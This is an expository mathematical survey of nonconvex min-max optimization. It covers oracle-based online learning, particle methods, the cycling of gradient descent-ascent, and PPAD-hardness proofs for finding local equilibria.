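A learner can still do well against a fully adversarial opponent when the Littlestone dimension is small. But the standard optimal algorithm has to compute Littlestone dimensions in every round, which is intractable even approximately. For some classes, no computer program can run the algorithm.

*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that uses only an empirical-risk oracle. If some function fits all the labels, the number of mistakes is at most exponential in L, however long the game lasts. Otherwise, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

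Following a single answer from the oracle is not enough, and a learner can gain a lot by combining several. In the earlier example, each function labels one whole number 1 and all others 0. If the correct label is always 0, the opponent can still make each answer wrong when the learner follows it alone, but a majority vote of three different functions from this class always predicts 0 and is never wrong.

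When no function fits all the labels, the learner can still compete with the best function by using experts built from a simpler learner. Suppose the simpler learner makes at most M mistakes whenever some function fits all the labels. For every set of at most M rounds, one expert runs the simpler learner and reverses its predictions in those rounds. One of these sets contains exactly the rounds where the simpler learner would disagree with the best function. The expert for that set reproduces the best function's labels, so running multiplicative weights on all the experts gives low regret.

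The difficulty is the number of experts, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ with 1,000 rounds and M = 8. The learner can eliminate most of them by discarding impossible label sequences, as in Attias and colleagues' algorithm. Very few remain, because a class of VC dimension 1 can label 1,000 points in at most 1,001 ways. The learner adjusts the remaining weights to account for all the experts that share the same labels, and the regret bound doesn't change.

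Even so, with VC dimension 2 and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm needs on the order of 10¹² oracle calls. Attias and colleagues also show how to use fewer calls by learning from only a sample of the rounds. In this example, that would reduce the number of calls to about 10⁸ but raise the average regret from about 0.01 to about 0.1, ignoring constants and the dependence on L. For a class with small L, their lower bound for regret of order √T is only about 100 calls here, so algorithms that need far fewer calls may exist.

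In a game, the empirical-risk oracle becomes a best-response oracle. Assos and colleagues show that players who use only such oracles can reach an approximate equilibrium, even with infinitely many actions, as long as the game does not contain long triangles like those in the game of naming the larger number. The game of naming the higher corner doesn't usefully meet this condition. If all N corners have different heights, it contains a triangle with about N rows, and L is about log₂ N. A bound exponential in L is then at least of order N, no better than trying every action.

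### Optimizing over distributions of networks

A nonconvex game becomes convex if each player treats their mixed strategy as the variable. If the players draw x and y from distributions p and q, the expected payoff is linear in p and linear in q, however irregular the payoff f(x, y) is. The space of distributions therefore has no bad local optima. But a distribution over network parameters is infinite-dimensional, so a computer has to approximate it.

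One approach is to run multiplicative weights directly on the continuous set, which requires the player to sample points with a density proportional to exp(−η × total past loss). Suggala and Netrapalli note that regret bounds for such methods assume an oracle that can do this sampling. Known sampling methods may take exponentially long if the loss has many deep valleys.

Particle methods instead represent each distribution by n points, called particles. For a generative adversarial network, this could mean training n image generators against n discriminators. Each particle takes gradient steps against the average of the opponent's particles.

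Gradient steps alone can get stuck. In the game with payoff (x − y)², suppose 60% of the maximizer's particles have moved to x = 1 and 40% to x = −1. The minimizer's particles settle at y = 0.2, and the payoff is 0.96. The maximizer could earn 1.44 by playing −1 every time, but the particles at 1 stay there because any small move would reduce the maximizer's payoff.

The player can fix this in two ways. One is to give each particle a weight and run multiplicative weights on the particles, which shifts probability toward −1 until the two ends are balanced. The other is to add random noise to every step, so that particles occasionally cross from one end to the other.

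Carles Domingo-Enrich and colleagues analyzed both methods in 2020 in the mean-field limit, where the number of particles is infinite. With noise of strength τ, also called the temperature, and a payoff penalty for concentrated strategies, the game has a unique equilibrium. If the noisy dynamics converge, they converge to this equilibrium, which is close to an equilibrium of the original game when τ is small. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also proved that n particles stay close to the mean-field limit over any fixed period if n is large enough.

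These results do not bound the running time. Consider the 100-dimensional cube again, where changing every coordinate by at most ε changes the payoff by at most ε. A player could spread its strategy evenly over a small cube of side r around its best point. This costs at most r in payoff and 100τ ln(1/r) in penalty, so at the equilibrium with noise neither player can gain more than

r + 100τ ln(1/r).

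Bringing this down to 0.05 with r = 0.025 requires τ to be about 0.00007. A particle typically takes time of order e^(h/τ) to cross a ridge of height h, which is more than 10⁶⁰⁰ for h = 0.1.

Yulong Lu proved in 2022 that the mean-field dynamics converge at any fixed temperature τ if one player moves sufficiently faster than the other, but the guaranteed convergence rate can fall exponentially as τ gets smaller. In 2024 Guillaume Wang and Lénaïc Chizat listed convergence when both players move at the same speed as an open problem.

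The number of particles needed is a separate difficulty. Lipton and Young's argument shows that in the 100-dimensional example, each player has a strategy within 0.1 of optimal that uses only 46,052 equally likely points. A player who knew these points could store them easily. But reweighting can only help if some particles are already near good points, and the number of particles needed to ensure this by covering the cube grows exponentially with the dimension.

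## Local equilibria and why gradient methods miss them

The methods so far produce mixtures. The alternative is a pure equilibrium, a pair of points (x, y) from which neither player can gain by moving alone. From here on, the minimizer picks x and the maximizer picks y, as is usual in min-max optimization.

Such a pair may not exist if the payoff is nonconvex, as in the (x − y)² game on [−1, 1]. Testing whether a given game has one is also intractable.

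### Deciding whether a pure solution exists

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a pure equilibrium, even if the equilibrium only has to be approximate, with a fixed ε. Their proof attaches a copy of the (x − y)² game to every clause of a logical formula.

The formula has at most three variables in each clause, and each variable appears in at most three clauses. Finding values that make such a formula true is NP-hard. The minimizer picks a number between 0 and 1 for each variable, which we can read as the probability that the variable is true. If we then set the variables independently at random, clause j fails with some probability Pⱼ. For the clause "a or b or not c", for example, this probability is (1 − a)(1 − b)c. For each clause, the minimizer also picks a number wⱼ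 and the maximizer a number zⱼ, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is the sum over all clauses of

Pⱼ(wⱼ − zⱼ)².

If some assignment makes the formula true, the minimizer can play it. Every Pⱼ is then 0, so the payoff is 0 whatever the maximizer does, and neither player can gain by moving.

Now suppose instead that the game has an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/384. For any clause, if wⱼ and zⱼ are at least ¼ apart, the minimizer could gain at least Pⱼ/16 by moving wⱼ to zⱼ. If they are closer, the maximizer could gain at least Pⱼ/16 by moving zⱼ to the end of the interval farther from wⱼ. Neither player can gain more than ε, so Pⱼ is at most 16/384, or 1/24. Each clause also shares variables with at most six others, so by the Lovász local lemma, a standard result about rare and mostly unrelated events, a random assignment has a positive chance of satisfying every clause. The game therefore has an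 ε-equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A bounded problem may have no point where the gradient is close to zero. For example, f(x) = x on [0, 1] has gradient 1 everywhere, although its minimum is at x = 0. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether a bounded problem has such a point is also NP-hard. A useful definition of local equilibrium therefore has to ignore distant moves and allow for solutions at the edge of the feasible set.

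### Two definitions of a local solution

A pair (x, y) is an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if

f(x, y) < f(x′, y) + ε and f(x, y) > f(x, y′) − ε

for all feasible x′ and y′ within a distance δ of x and y. Neither player can then gain ε or more by a short move.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, use a condition on the gradients instead. A pair is an ε-first-order stationary point if

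−∇ₓf · (x′ − x) ≤ ε and ∇ᵧf · (y′ − y) ≤ ε

for all feasible x′ and y′, near or far. In the example f(x) = x, the point x = 0 satisfies this because the only feasible moves are to the right, where f is higher. Bernasconi and colleagues describe the condition as very weak, because the standard kinds of local solution all satisfy it.

The two definitions agree up to a change in accuracy. Let L now be the smoothness constant of f, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The change in payoff from a move of length δ then differs from its first-order estimate by at most Lδ²/2. So at an ε-first-order stationary point, neither player can gain more than ε + Lδ²/2 by moving at most δ.

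In the other direction, suppose moving to some distant point would give an improvement of g according to the gradient, and let D be the diameter of the player's feasible set. Moving only a distance δ toward that point would gain the player at least gδ/D − Lδ²/2, which is at most ε at an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium. Setting δ = √(ε/L) gives g ≤ 1.5D√(εL). With D = L = 1, an ε of 0.00004 and a δ of about 0.006 are enough to bring g below 0.01.

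### How the problem changes with δ

Let G be the Lipschitz constant of f, which limits how fast the payoff can change. Daskalakis and colleagues distinguish three ranges of δ. The last column gives an example with ε = 0.01 and G = L = 1.

| Range of δ | Existence | Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ε/G | Every feasible pair is a local equilibrium | None | δ < 0.01 |
| From ε/G to √(2ε/L) | Always exists | PPAD-complete for the larger δ in this range | 0.01 ≤ δ < 0.14 |
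| About the width of the feasible set | May not exist | NP-hard | δ ≥ 1 on the unit cube |

In the first row, no move is long enough to change the payoff by ε. In the range between the second and third rows, whether a local equilibrium exists depends on the game.

In the (x − y)² game with ε = 0.01, for example, every pair with x = y is a local equilibrium for δ below 0.1, because the maximizer can gain at most δ² by moving. But no local equilibria exist once δ reaches 0.25. The minimizer is satisfied only when x and y are less than 0.1 apart, and from there the maximizer can gain more than 0.0125 by moving 0.25 in one direction or the other.

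We may also learn little about the whole game from a local solution. At the stationary point x = y = 0, the payoff is 0, the lowest possible, but the game's value in mixed strategies is 1.

Gradient descent-ascent, in which the minimizer steps down the gradient while the maximizer steps up it, can lead the players to such a point. Suppose they start at x = 0 and y = 0.1 with a step size of 0.1. The maximizer retreats as fast as the minimizer approaches, so the gap stays at 0.1 until the maximizer reaches the endpoint y = 1 after 45 steps. The minimizer then closes the gap and the payoff falls to 0. The maximizer could raise the payoff to 4 by jumping to −1, but its gradient shrinks to zero and doesn't reflect this possible gain.

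### Why a local equilibrium exists

Daskalakis and colleagues prove existence when f is smooth and the players' feasible sets X and Y are convex, closed and bounded. They use Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map from such a set to itself leaves some point in place.

1. Consider the map that performs one step of projected gradient descent-ascent. It sends x to the point of X nearest to x − ∇ₓf, and y to the point of Y nearest to y + ∇ᵧf.
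2. The gradient of a smooth function is continuous, and so is moving to the nearest point of a convex set. By Brouwer's theorem, the map has a fixed point (x, y).
3. If p is the point of a convex set nearest to u, then (u − p) · (x′ − p) ≤ 0 for every x′ in the set. At the fixed point, x is the nearest point to x − ∇ₓf, so −∇ₓf · (x′ − x) ≤ 0. The same argument for y gives ∇ᵧf · (y′ − y) ≤ 0. The fixed point is therefore first-order stationary with ε = 0.
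4. Because f is smooth, neither player can gain more than Lδ²/2 by moving at most δ. This is less than ε if δ < √(2ε/L).

If the constraints are coupled, so that only certain pairs (x, y) are feasible, the map projects the pair as a whole. The third step then compares the fixed point with pairs in which only one player has moved.

Brouwer's theorem gives no quick way to find the fixed point, and the search is PPAD-hard. In the fourth step, the tolerance ε is also just large enough to cover the effect of curvature, so the definition cannot distinguish local minima from local maxima.

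*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example f = sin(x + y). Both players' gradients equal cos(x + y), which vanishes only at crests and troughs. The minimizer can gain by moving in either direction from a crest, and the maximizer can gain by moving in either direction from a trough, so the function has no exact local equilibrium. But a player who moves a distance δ from one of these points gains at most δ²/2, so every crest and trough is an approximate local equilibrium for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.14.

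### When one player moves first

The definitions above assume the players move simultaneously, which Jin and colleagues argue is wrong for most games in machine learning. In adversarial training, for example, one player picks a classifier, and the other then picks noise to fool that classifier. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference when players use mixed strategies, but it can matter when each player picks a single point. In the (x − y)² game, a minimizer who goes first should play x = 0 and will lose 1. If the maximizer goes first, the minimizer can copy its choice and lose nothing.

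Jin and colleagues therefore propose the local minimax point, where y is a local maximum for the given x and the minimizer cannot gain from a small move once the maximizer has made its best nearby reply. The second condition must hold however small the neighborhood of allowed replies is.

For example, let f = −x² + 5xy − y². At (0, 0), the minimizer could gain by changing x if y stayed at 0, so the point is not an exact local equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But if the maximizer can respond to the change in x, it can choose y = 2.5x and raise the payoff to 5.25x². The minimizer therefore does best to stay at x = 0, which makes (0, 0) a local minimax point.

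Jin and colleagues proved that as the maximizer's steps grow without bound relative to the minimizer's, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent are, in the limit, exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. In the example, the method with small steps converges to (0, 0) from nearby points if the maximizer's steps are larger than the minimizer's, but not if they are equal.

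Local minimax points do not always exist, however, and the best first move overall may not belong to one. In the (x − y)² game, a minimizer who goes first does best by playing x = 0, and the maximizer can reply with y = 1. The minimizer's gradient there is −2, so gradient descent would move x toward 1. That would be a mistake, because the maximizer would then jump to y = −1. A local definition can't account for this jump, and the game has no local minimax point.

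### Cycling in the simplest game

The fixed points of projected gradient descent-ascent are first-order stationary points, so simply running the method seems a natural way to find one. But it can fail even when the payoff is linear for each player. Let f = xy, where x and y can be any real numbers. The only solution is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the players move from (x, y) to (x − 0.1y, y + 0.1x), and the squared distance from the solution becomes

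(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

The players' squared distance from the solution grows by 1% at every step. They go around the solution about once every 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started. They move outward because each step follows the tangent to a circle around the solution and lands slightly outside that circle. With infinitely small steps, they would stay on the circle.

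Averaging solves the problem if the players keep to bounded sets and use suitable step sizes. Suppose both choose from [−1, 1]. With the right step size, the regret bound for online gradient descent limits each player's average regret to at most 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. For this payoff, the sum of the two average regrets is at least |x̄| + |ȳ|, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the points played, so the average point is within 0.04 of the solution even though the players keep circling. Without bounds and with the step size fixed at 0.1, averaging helps only for a while. If the players start at a distance of 1 from the solution, their average is about 0.12 away after 200 steps but about 1.4 away after 1,000.

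Another remedy is the extra-gradient method, in which the players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and use them to move from the original point. With f = xy and a step size of 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium at the origin shrinks by about 1% per step instead of growing.

### Cycles that attract

Neither remedy is reliable in nonconvex games. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the same payoff:

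f = xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where c is a small positive number such as 0.01. The origin is still the only point where both gradients vanish. With infinitely small steps, half the squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate c(y² − y⁴). Around a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The distance therefore tends to grow when r² is below 4/3 and to shrink when r² is above it. Players who start at almost any point end up circling at a distance of about 1.15, where the gradients are nowhere near zero.

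Small extra-gradient steps don't prevent this. Their inward pull is proportional to the square of the step size, while the outward push of the new term is proportional to the step size. With c = 0.01, the push is stronger near the origin once the step size falls below about 0.01. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the method would still reach the origin from nearby, but the origin is a bad point for the maximizer because, when x = 0, the payoff has a local minimum at y = 0. Averaging the points on the cycle also gives the origin.

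Hsieh and colleagues proved a general result about such cycles under four main assumptions:

- The players' choices are unbounded.
- The step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- Any noise in the gradients averages to zero and has bounded variance.
- Far from the origin, the gradients do not push the players farther out.

In the long run, gradient descent-ascent, extra-gradient and many related methods then follow the same path as gradient descent-ascent with infinitely small steps. If that path has an attracting cycle, players who start close enough to it and take small enough steps converge to the cycle with high probability, even if they take turns updating.

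A cycle can also keep the players from reaching a good solution. In a second example, Hsieh and colleagues construct a payoff with a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4) and two cycles around it. The inner cycle repels the players, so those who start outside it move away from the solution and toward the outer cycle. They also plotted the average of the points played and found that it can settle at a point where the gradients are not zero.

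### A game with nowhere good to stop

One might still hope for a cleverer algorithm that always converges to a sensible point. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed a game in which no such algorithm can exist. Each player minimizes a separate loss:

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + h

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − h,

where h = ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)). The terms xy + h are a transfer from one player to the other, and the remaining terms depend only on a player's own choice. The game is therefore not zero-sum, although the interaction between the players is.

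In Letcher's game, both players' losses tend to infinity as the players move far from the origin in any direction. A single loss with this property always has a minimum, and under mild conditions gradient descent on it converges to a point where the gradient vanishes. In this game, however, both players' gradients vanish only at the origin, which is a strict maximum, meaning that either player would lower their loss by making any small change to their own choice.

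Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two requirements. It may stop only where both gradients vanish, and it must almost never converge to a strict maximum from a random starting point. Any algorithm in this game has one of four outcomes:

- It diverges, and both losses become infinite.
- It converges to the strict maximum.
- It converges to a point where some gradient is not zero.
- It stays within a bounded region but never converges.

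A reasonable algorithm either diverges or keeps moving forever. Unlike the result on attracting cycles, this one does not require the step size to shrink, and it holds no matter how the algorithm uses its past positions. In Letcher's experiments, gradient descent-ascent and several methods designed to improve on it cycled in all 1,000 runs with a step size of 0.01.

#### The zero-sum version

The first game can't be made zero-sum, because two opposite losses cannot both tend to infinity. Letcher therefore gives a second game, with payoff

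f = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Here too, the gradients vanish only at the origin, where the minimizer is on a hilltop and the maximizer is in a valley. With infinitely small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴.

This is positive everywhere within a distance of 1, except at the origin, and negative beyond a distance of √2. The players therefore end up moving around the origin between these two distances and never settle. Letcher proved that certain existing methods, including extra-gradient, fail to converge in this game from almost every starting point if their steps are small enough. The proof for this game does not cover other methods.

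The example also shows how weak an equilibrium the existence theorem can guarantee. Suppose each player must choose from [−2, 2]. At the edges, the gradients push both players back inside, so the origin is the only exact first-order stationary point and must be the fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.14, the origin is a local min-max equilibrium, even though each player would gain by moving in either direction. A method can converge to this equilibrium only by violating Letcher's second requirement.

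Algorithms can fail even when a game has a good solution. Letcher showed this by changing the first game in a tiny region around the origin, so that the origin became a strict minimum and the only point where the gradients vanish. For any reasonable algorithm and any fixed distribution of starting points over a bounded region, the changed region can be made small enough that the algorithm misses the minimum with probability as close to 1 as desired.

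In ordinary gradient descent, the value of the function being minimized measures progress. Letcher also proved that no continuous function of the players' positions can do this for a reasonable algorithm that stays bounded in either of the two original games, if the algorithm's next step depends only on the current position.

Neither Letcher nor Hsieh and colleagues settle whether such cycles arise in large applications like generative adversarial networks, where good solutions may attract the players from a much wider region. These examples also don't show that stationary points are hard to compute. Each of Letcher's games has only two variables, so a grid search would quickly find the origin.

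## Finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard

Grid search is too slow when each player has 100 variables. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that no method is fast on every smooth nonconvex-nonconcave game unless PPAD equals P. They showed that finding a first-order stationary point is PPAD-hard even if each player picks freely from the cube [0,1]ᵈ and ε is as large as the inverse of some polynomial in d.

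Their proof builds on earlier results for coupled constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may do.

### Turning a vector field into a game

The starting point is a variational inequality. Suppose a function F assigns a vector F(z) to every point z of a cube. The task is to find a point z such that

F(z) · (z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in the cube.

If we picture −F(z) as the force on a particle at z, a solution is a point where the particle doesn't move, either because the force is zero or because it only pushes the particle against the walls.

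If F is the gradient of some function, the particle always moves downhill, and the function's value measures the particle's progress. But F can be any continuous vector field, including one that sends the particle around in circles. Finding a solution is PPAD-hard even when F(z) = Dz + c for a matrix D and a vector c.

To see why, consider a polymatrix game, in which each of many players plays a separate two-player game with each of the others and adds up the payoffs. Suppose each player has two actions. Let zⱼ be the probability that player j picks the first action, and let Fⱼ(z) be what the player would lose by picking it instead of the second. Fⱼ is linear in the other players' probabilities. In equilibrium, a player never picks the worse action, so zⱼ = 0 whenever Fⱼ(z) > 0, and zⱼ = 1 whenever Fⱼ(z) < 0. These are exactly the conditions of the variational inequality, so solving it means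 finding a Nash equilibrium of the polymatrix game, which is PPAD-hard.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues used this reduction in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024). They showed that the linear problem, which they call LinVI, stays PPAD-complete even if each coordinate may violate its condition by a small constant ρ.

Any such F can be turned into a zero-sum game with the payoff

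f(x, y) = F(x) · (x − y).

Its gradients are

∇ₓf = F(x) + J(x)ᵀ(x − y)

∇ᵧf = −F(x),

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F, which is just D in the linear case. The minimizer moves against the first gradient and the maximizer moves along the second. Apart from the error term J(x)ᵀ(x − y), both players therefore move in the direction −F(x). If x = y the error term vanishes, and a stationary point of the game solves the variational inequality.

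If x and y are far apart, the error term can create false solutions. In one dimension, let F(z) = ½ − z, so that f = (½ − x)(x − y). The variational inequality on [0, 1] has the solutions 0, ½ and 1, but the game also has a stationary point at x = ¼ and y = 0. There F(x) = ¼ and the error term is −¼, so their sum, the minimizer's gradient, is zero. The maximizer could improve only by lowering y, which is already at its lower bound.

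A coupled constraint removes these false solutions. Suppose every coordinate of x must be within r of the same coordinate of y, for some small r. The error term is then small too. The constraint might also stop one player from moving a coordinate in a given direction, but it can't stop both. If Fⱼ(x) is clearly positive, both players want to lower their j-th coordinate, and whichever player has the larger one can lower it by r, or to 0 if that is nearer. So at a stationary point with small enough ε, both coordinates must already be close to 0, as the variational inequality requires.

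### What the coupled constraints contribute

Daskalakis and colleagues were the first to prove PPAD-hardness under coupled constraints, with a much longer proof. They divided a cube into small cells and gave each corner d of 2d colors, one direction for each coordinate. The hard problem, BiSperner, is to find neighboring corners that together have all 2d colors. They then built a smooth payoff whose gradients follow the colors. Blending the colors smoothly produced unwanted terms that depend on x − y, and they needed the coupling to keep these terms small.

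The 2024 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues replaces the coloring with the explicit payoff (Dx + c) · (x − y), which is quadratic in x and linear in y. It also covers smaller values of δ. The problem is trivial when δ is below ε/G, and the original proof required δ to exceed that threshold by a factor of order d³⁰, while the new one requires a factor of order √d. For d = 100, ignoring constants, this reduces the factor from 10⁶⁰ to 10.

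Checking whether a proposed pair is a local min-max equilibrium is intractable in general. The completeness results therefore concern fixed points of gradient descent-ascent, which anyone can check by computing one step.

The new proof also showed that the constraints cause much of the difficulty. If the players chose independently, known methods would efficiently find a stationary point of the same payoff, because it is linear in y. Bernasconi and colleagues went further and let each player have a different constraint. Suppose the minimizer can choose any x in the cube, the maximizer must play y = x, and the payoff is f = x · F(y). The minimizer's gradient is F(y), which equals F(x), so there is no error term. When F is linear, the payoff is bilinear. Bilinear games are the easiest kind under ordinary constraints, but with these constraints finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

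Such rules are unnatural in machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, the generator's parameters do not limit which parameters the discriminator may have. So a hardness result that depends on coupling left open whether the games people want to solve are hard.

### Symmetric equilibria and teams

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, required symmetry instead of a coupled constraint. A zero-sum game is symmetric if both players have the same feasible set and f(x, y) = −f(y, x), so swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs. Such a game always has a stationary point with x = y. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic payoffs and inverse-polynomial ε.

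The idea is to hide a general-sum game inside the zero-sum one. Take a symmetric two-player game with payoff matrix R, where finding an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixed strategy is PPAD-hard. One payoff that works is

f(x, y) = ½(y − x) · R(x + y),

where x and y are mixed strategies. At x = y = z the maximizer's gradient is Rz, which lists what each action earns against z in the original game. The point is stationary exactly when no action earns more than z itself, and the minimizer's condition turns out to be the same.

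This rules out a large family of algorithms. If both players follow the same update rule from the same starting point, they stay at x = y forever, so they can only converge to a symmetric stationary point. Unless PPAD equals P, no such pair of players converges in polynomial time on every game. But the game might also have stationary points with x ≠ y that another algorithm could find easily. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to tell whether a stationary point with x and y far apart exists, but this does not show that finding an arbitrary stationary point is hard.

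They also studied team games, in which the members of a team share one payoff but randomize independently. A team's expected payoff involves products of its members' probabilities, so it is usually nonconvex in their joint strategy. Getting close to an exact solution is hard even when a team of only two players faces one adversary.

The proof uses the adversary to enforce symmetry. Suppose two teammates with mixed strategies x and y play a game with a common symmetric payoff matrix A. Finding the best pair of actions is easy, but finding an equilibrium with x = y is CLS-complete. The adversary can bet that one teammate plays a certain action more often than the other, and receives the difference in probability times a large number. The adversary can also decline to bet and take a fixed reward.

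If the teammates' probabilities differ noticeably, the adversary earns more by betting than by taking the fixed reward. But then either teammate could make every bet worthless by copying the other, so this is not an equilibrium. When the teammates' probabilities are close, the adversary nearly always declines to bet and barely affects the original game. For example, with 10 actions and an equilibrium accurate to 10⁻⁸, the teammates' probabilities for each action differ by at most 0.0002, and the adversary declines at least 98% of the time.

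Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in two-against-one games is CLS-complete, but only for exponentially small ε. Efficient algorithms exist for moderate accuracy because the payoff is linear in the single adversary's strategy.

### Why one player can't be paid to imitate the other

The coupled constraint is hard to replace with a payoff term that keeps x near y. Proofs about general-sum games often use such a term, which rewards one player for copying the other. In a zero-sum game, however, a term that rewards the minimizer for closing the gap rewards the maximizer equally for widening it, as in the (x − y)² game.

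Bernasconi and Castiglioni stopped trying to keep x near y and instead used the gap between them to store information. A large gap encodes part of the solution to one PPAD-hard problem. If the gap is unexpectedly small, it gives a solution to another PPAD-hard problem.

The first problem is Pure-Circuit, which Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues introduced in 2022. It concerns a circuit that may contain loops. Each node has the value 0, 1 or "undetermined", and each node is the output of exactly one gate. There are two types of gate:

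- A NOR gate has two inputs and one output. If both inputs are 0, the output must be 1. If either input is 1, the output must be 0. Otherwise the output can be anything.
- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

For example, let a PURIFY gate copy node a to nodes b and c, and let a NOR gate with inputs b and c produce a. If a were 1, then b and c would be 1, and the NOR gate would set a to 0. If a were 0, then b and c would be 0, and the NOR gate would set a to 1. So a must be undetermined, and one solution is to set b to 0 and leave c undetermined. Every circuit has a solution, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

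The second problem is LinVI, and the payoff contains a copy of it at every node of the circuit.

### Storing bits as gaps

Suppose the LinVI problem has m variables. At each node of the circuit, the minimizer picks n points x₁, …, xₙ in [0,1]ᵐ and the maximizer picks n points y₁, …, yₙ. Let R be the sum of the squared distances between xᵢ and yᵢ. We read the node as 0 if R is at most 3m, as 1 if R is at least 3m + 1, and as undetermined in between.

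Each gate computes a signal s between 0 and 1 for its output node, using only the gaps at its input nodes. With the minimizer choosing x, the node contributes

s · Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) + Σᵢ Mᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|²

to the payoff, where F(z) = Dz + c is the LinVI function and the Mᵢ are fixed numbers. The aim is that every stationary point has a large gap when s = 1 and a small one when s = 0.

The difficulty is that the gap at a node also affects the gates that use this node as an input. A player who changes the gap changes the signals of those gates, and so the payoff at other nodes. The full gradients for copy i are

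∇ₓ: s[F(xᵢ) + Dᵀ(xᵢ − yᵢ)] + 2(Mᵢ + Δ)(xᵢ − yᵢ)

∇ᵧ: −sF(xᵢ) − 2(Mᵢ + Δ)(xᵢ − yᵢ),

where Δ is the unwanted influence of the later gates. It is the same for all n copies at a node, but its value depends on the solution, so nobody can subtract it in advance.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore guess it by spacing the numbers Mᵢ at intervals of h from about −hn/2 to hn/2. If some Mᵢ is close to −Δ, the unwanted term nearly cancels in that copy, leaving the embedded variational inequality.

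### Why one of the guesses must be right

More copies cover a wider range of guesses, but they also add terms to the payoff, which could make Δ grow just as fast. The proof has to show that it doesn't.

If the guess in a copy is bad, so that Mᵢ + Δ is far from zero, the last term in the gradients dominates and pushes both players in the same direction. One player moves away from the other until it reaches a wall of the cube. The other then catches up, as in the (x − y)² game, so the gap is small.

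To make this exact, let g be the gap between xᵢ and yᵢ in one coordinate. By closing the gap, the player who is chasing would gain at least

2|Mᵢ + Δ|g² − 3msg

according to its gradient. At a stationary point this is at most ε, which implies

g ≤ 3ms/|Mᵢ + Δ| + √(ε/|Mᵢ + Δ|).

The second term is negligible because ε is tiny. At most two of the guesses lie within h of −Δ, at most two more lie between h and 2h away, and so on. Adding up one coordinate's gaps over all n copies therefore gives at most about

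2 + (6m/h)(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n).

The sum in brackets is the harmonic sum, which grows only as the logarithm of n and is about 14.4 for a million copies. Δ is at most a fixed multiple of the total gaps at other nodes, so it also grows logarithmically, while the range of the guesses grows in proportion to n. A large enough n, still polynomial in the size of the problem, therefore ensures that the guesses reach −Δ at every node. At least 1/h copies then have |Mᵢ + Δ| ≤ 1.

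### A single NOR gate

Suppose m = 10 and ρ = 0.1. A node then counts as 0 if R is at most 30 and as 1 if R is at least 31. The construction sets h = ρ²/(1,024m²), so about 10 million copies at each node have a good guess.

A NOR gate converts each input's R into a number that rises smoothly from 0 at R = 30 to 1 at R = 31. It adds the two numbers and outputs a signal of 1 if the sum is at most ¼ and 0 if the sum is at least ½, changing smoothly in between.

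If either input is 1, the sum is at least 1 and the signal is 0, so the variational inequality disappears from the gradients. The gaps then close in all but at most two copies. Each of those adds at most 10 to R, so R is at most slightly above 20 and the output node is 0, as the gate requires.

If both inputs are 0, the signal is 1. In each of the 10 million copies with a good guess, there are two possibilities:

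- The gaps in the 10 coordinates add up to at least 0.01. The copy then adds at least 0.00001 to R.
- The gaps add up to less than 0.01. The error terms are then so small that xᵢ satisfies every condition of the variational inequality to within 0.1, which solves LinVI.

If no copy solves LinVI, R is at least about 100 and the output node is 1, again as required.

PURIFY gates work similarly but use different thresholds for their two outputs. If the input's number is at least ⅓, the first signal is 1, and if it is at most ⅔, the second signal is 0. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one output is always determined.

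Given any stationary point, one can therefore check whether any copy at any node solves LinVI. If none does, all the gates work and the gaps give a solution to Pure-Circuit. Both problems are PPAD-hard, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni construct an instance of each from the same instance of End-of-the-Line, so a solution to either gives an end of the line.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni explain that payoffs of this type, which vanish whenever x = y, cannot always force the players apart when s = 1. When x = y, the two players' gradients are opposite, so both want to move in the same direction. By Brouwer's theorem, there is some such point where neither can move that way, and that point is an equilibrium with no gap. Since the construction can't eliminate these equilibria, it makes them hard to find.

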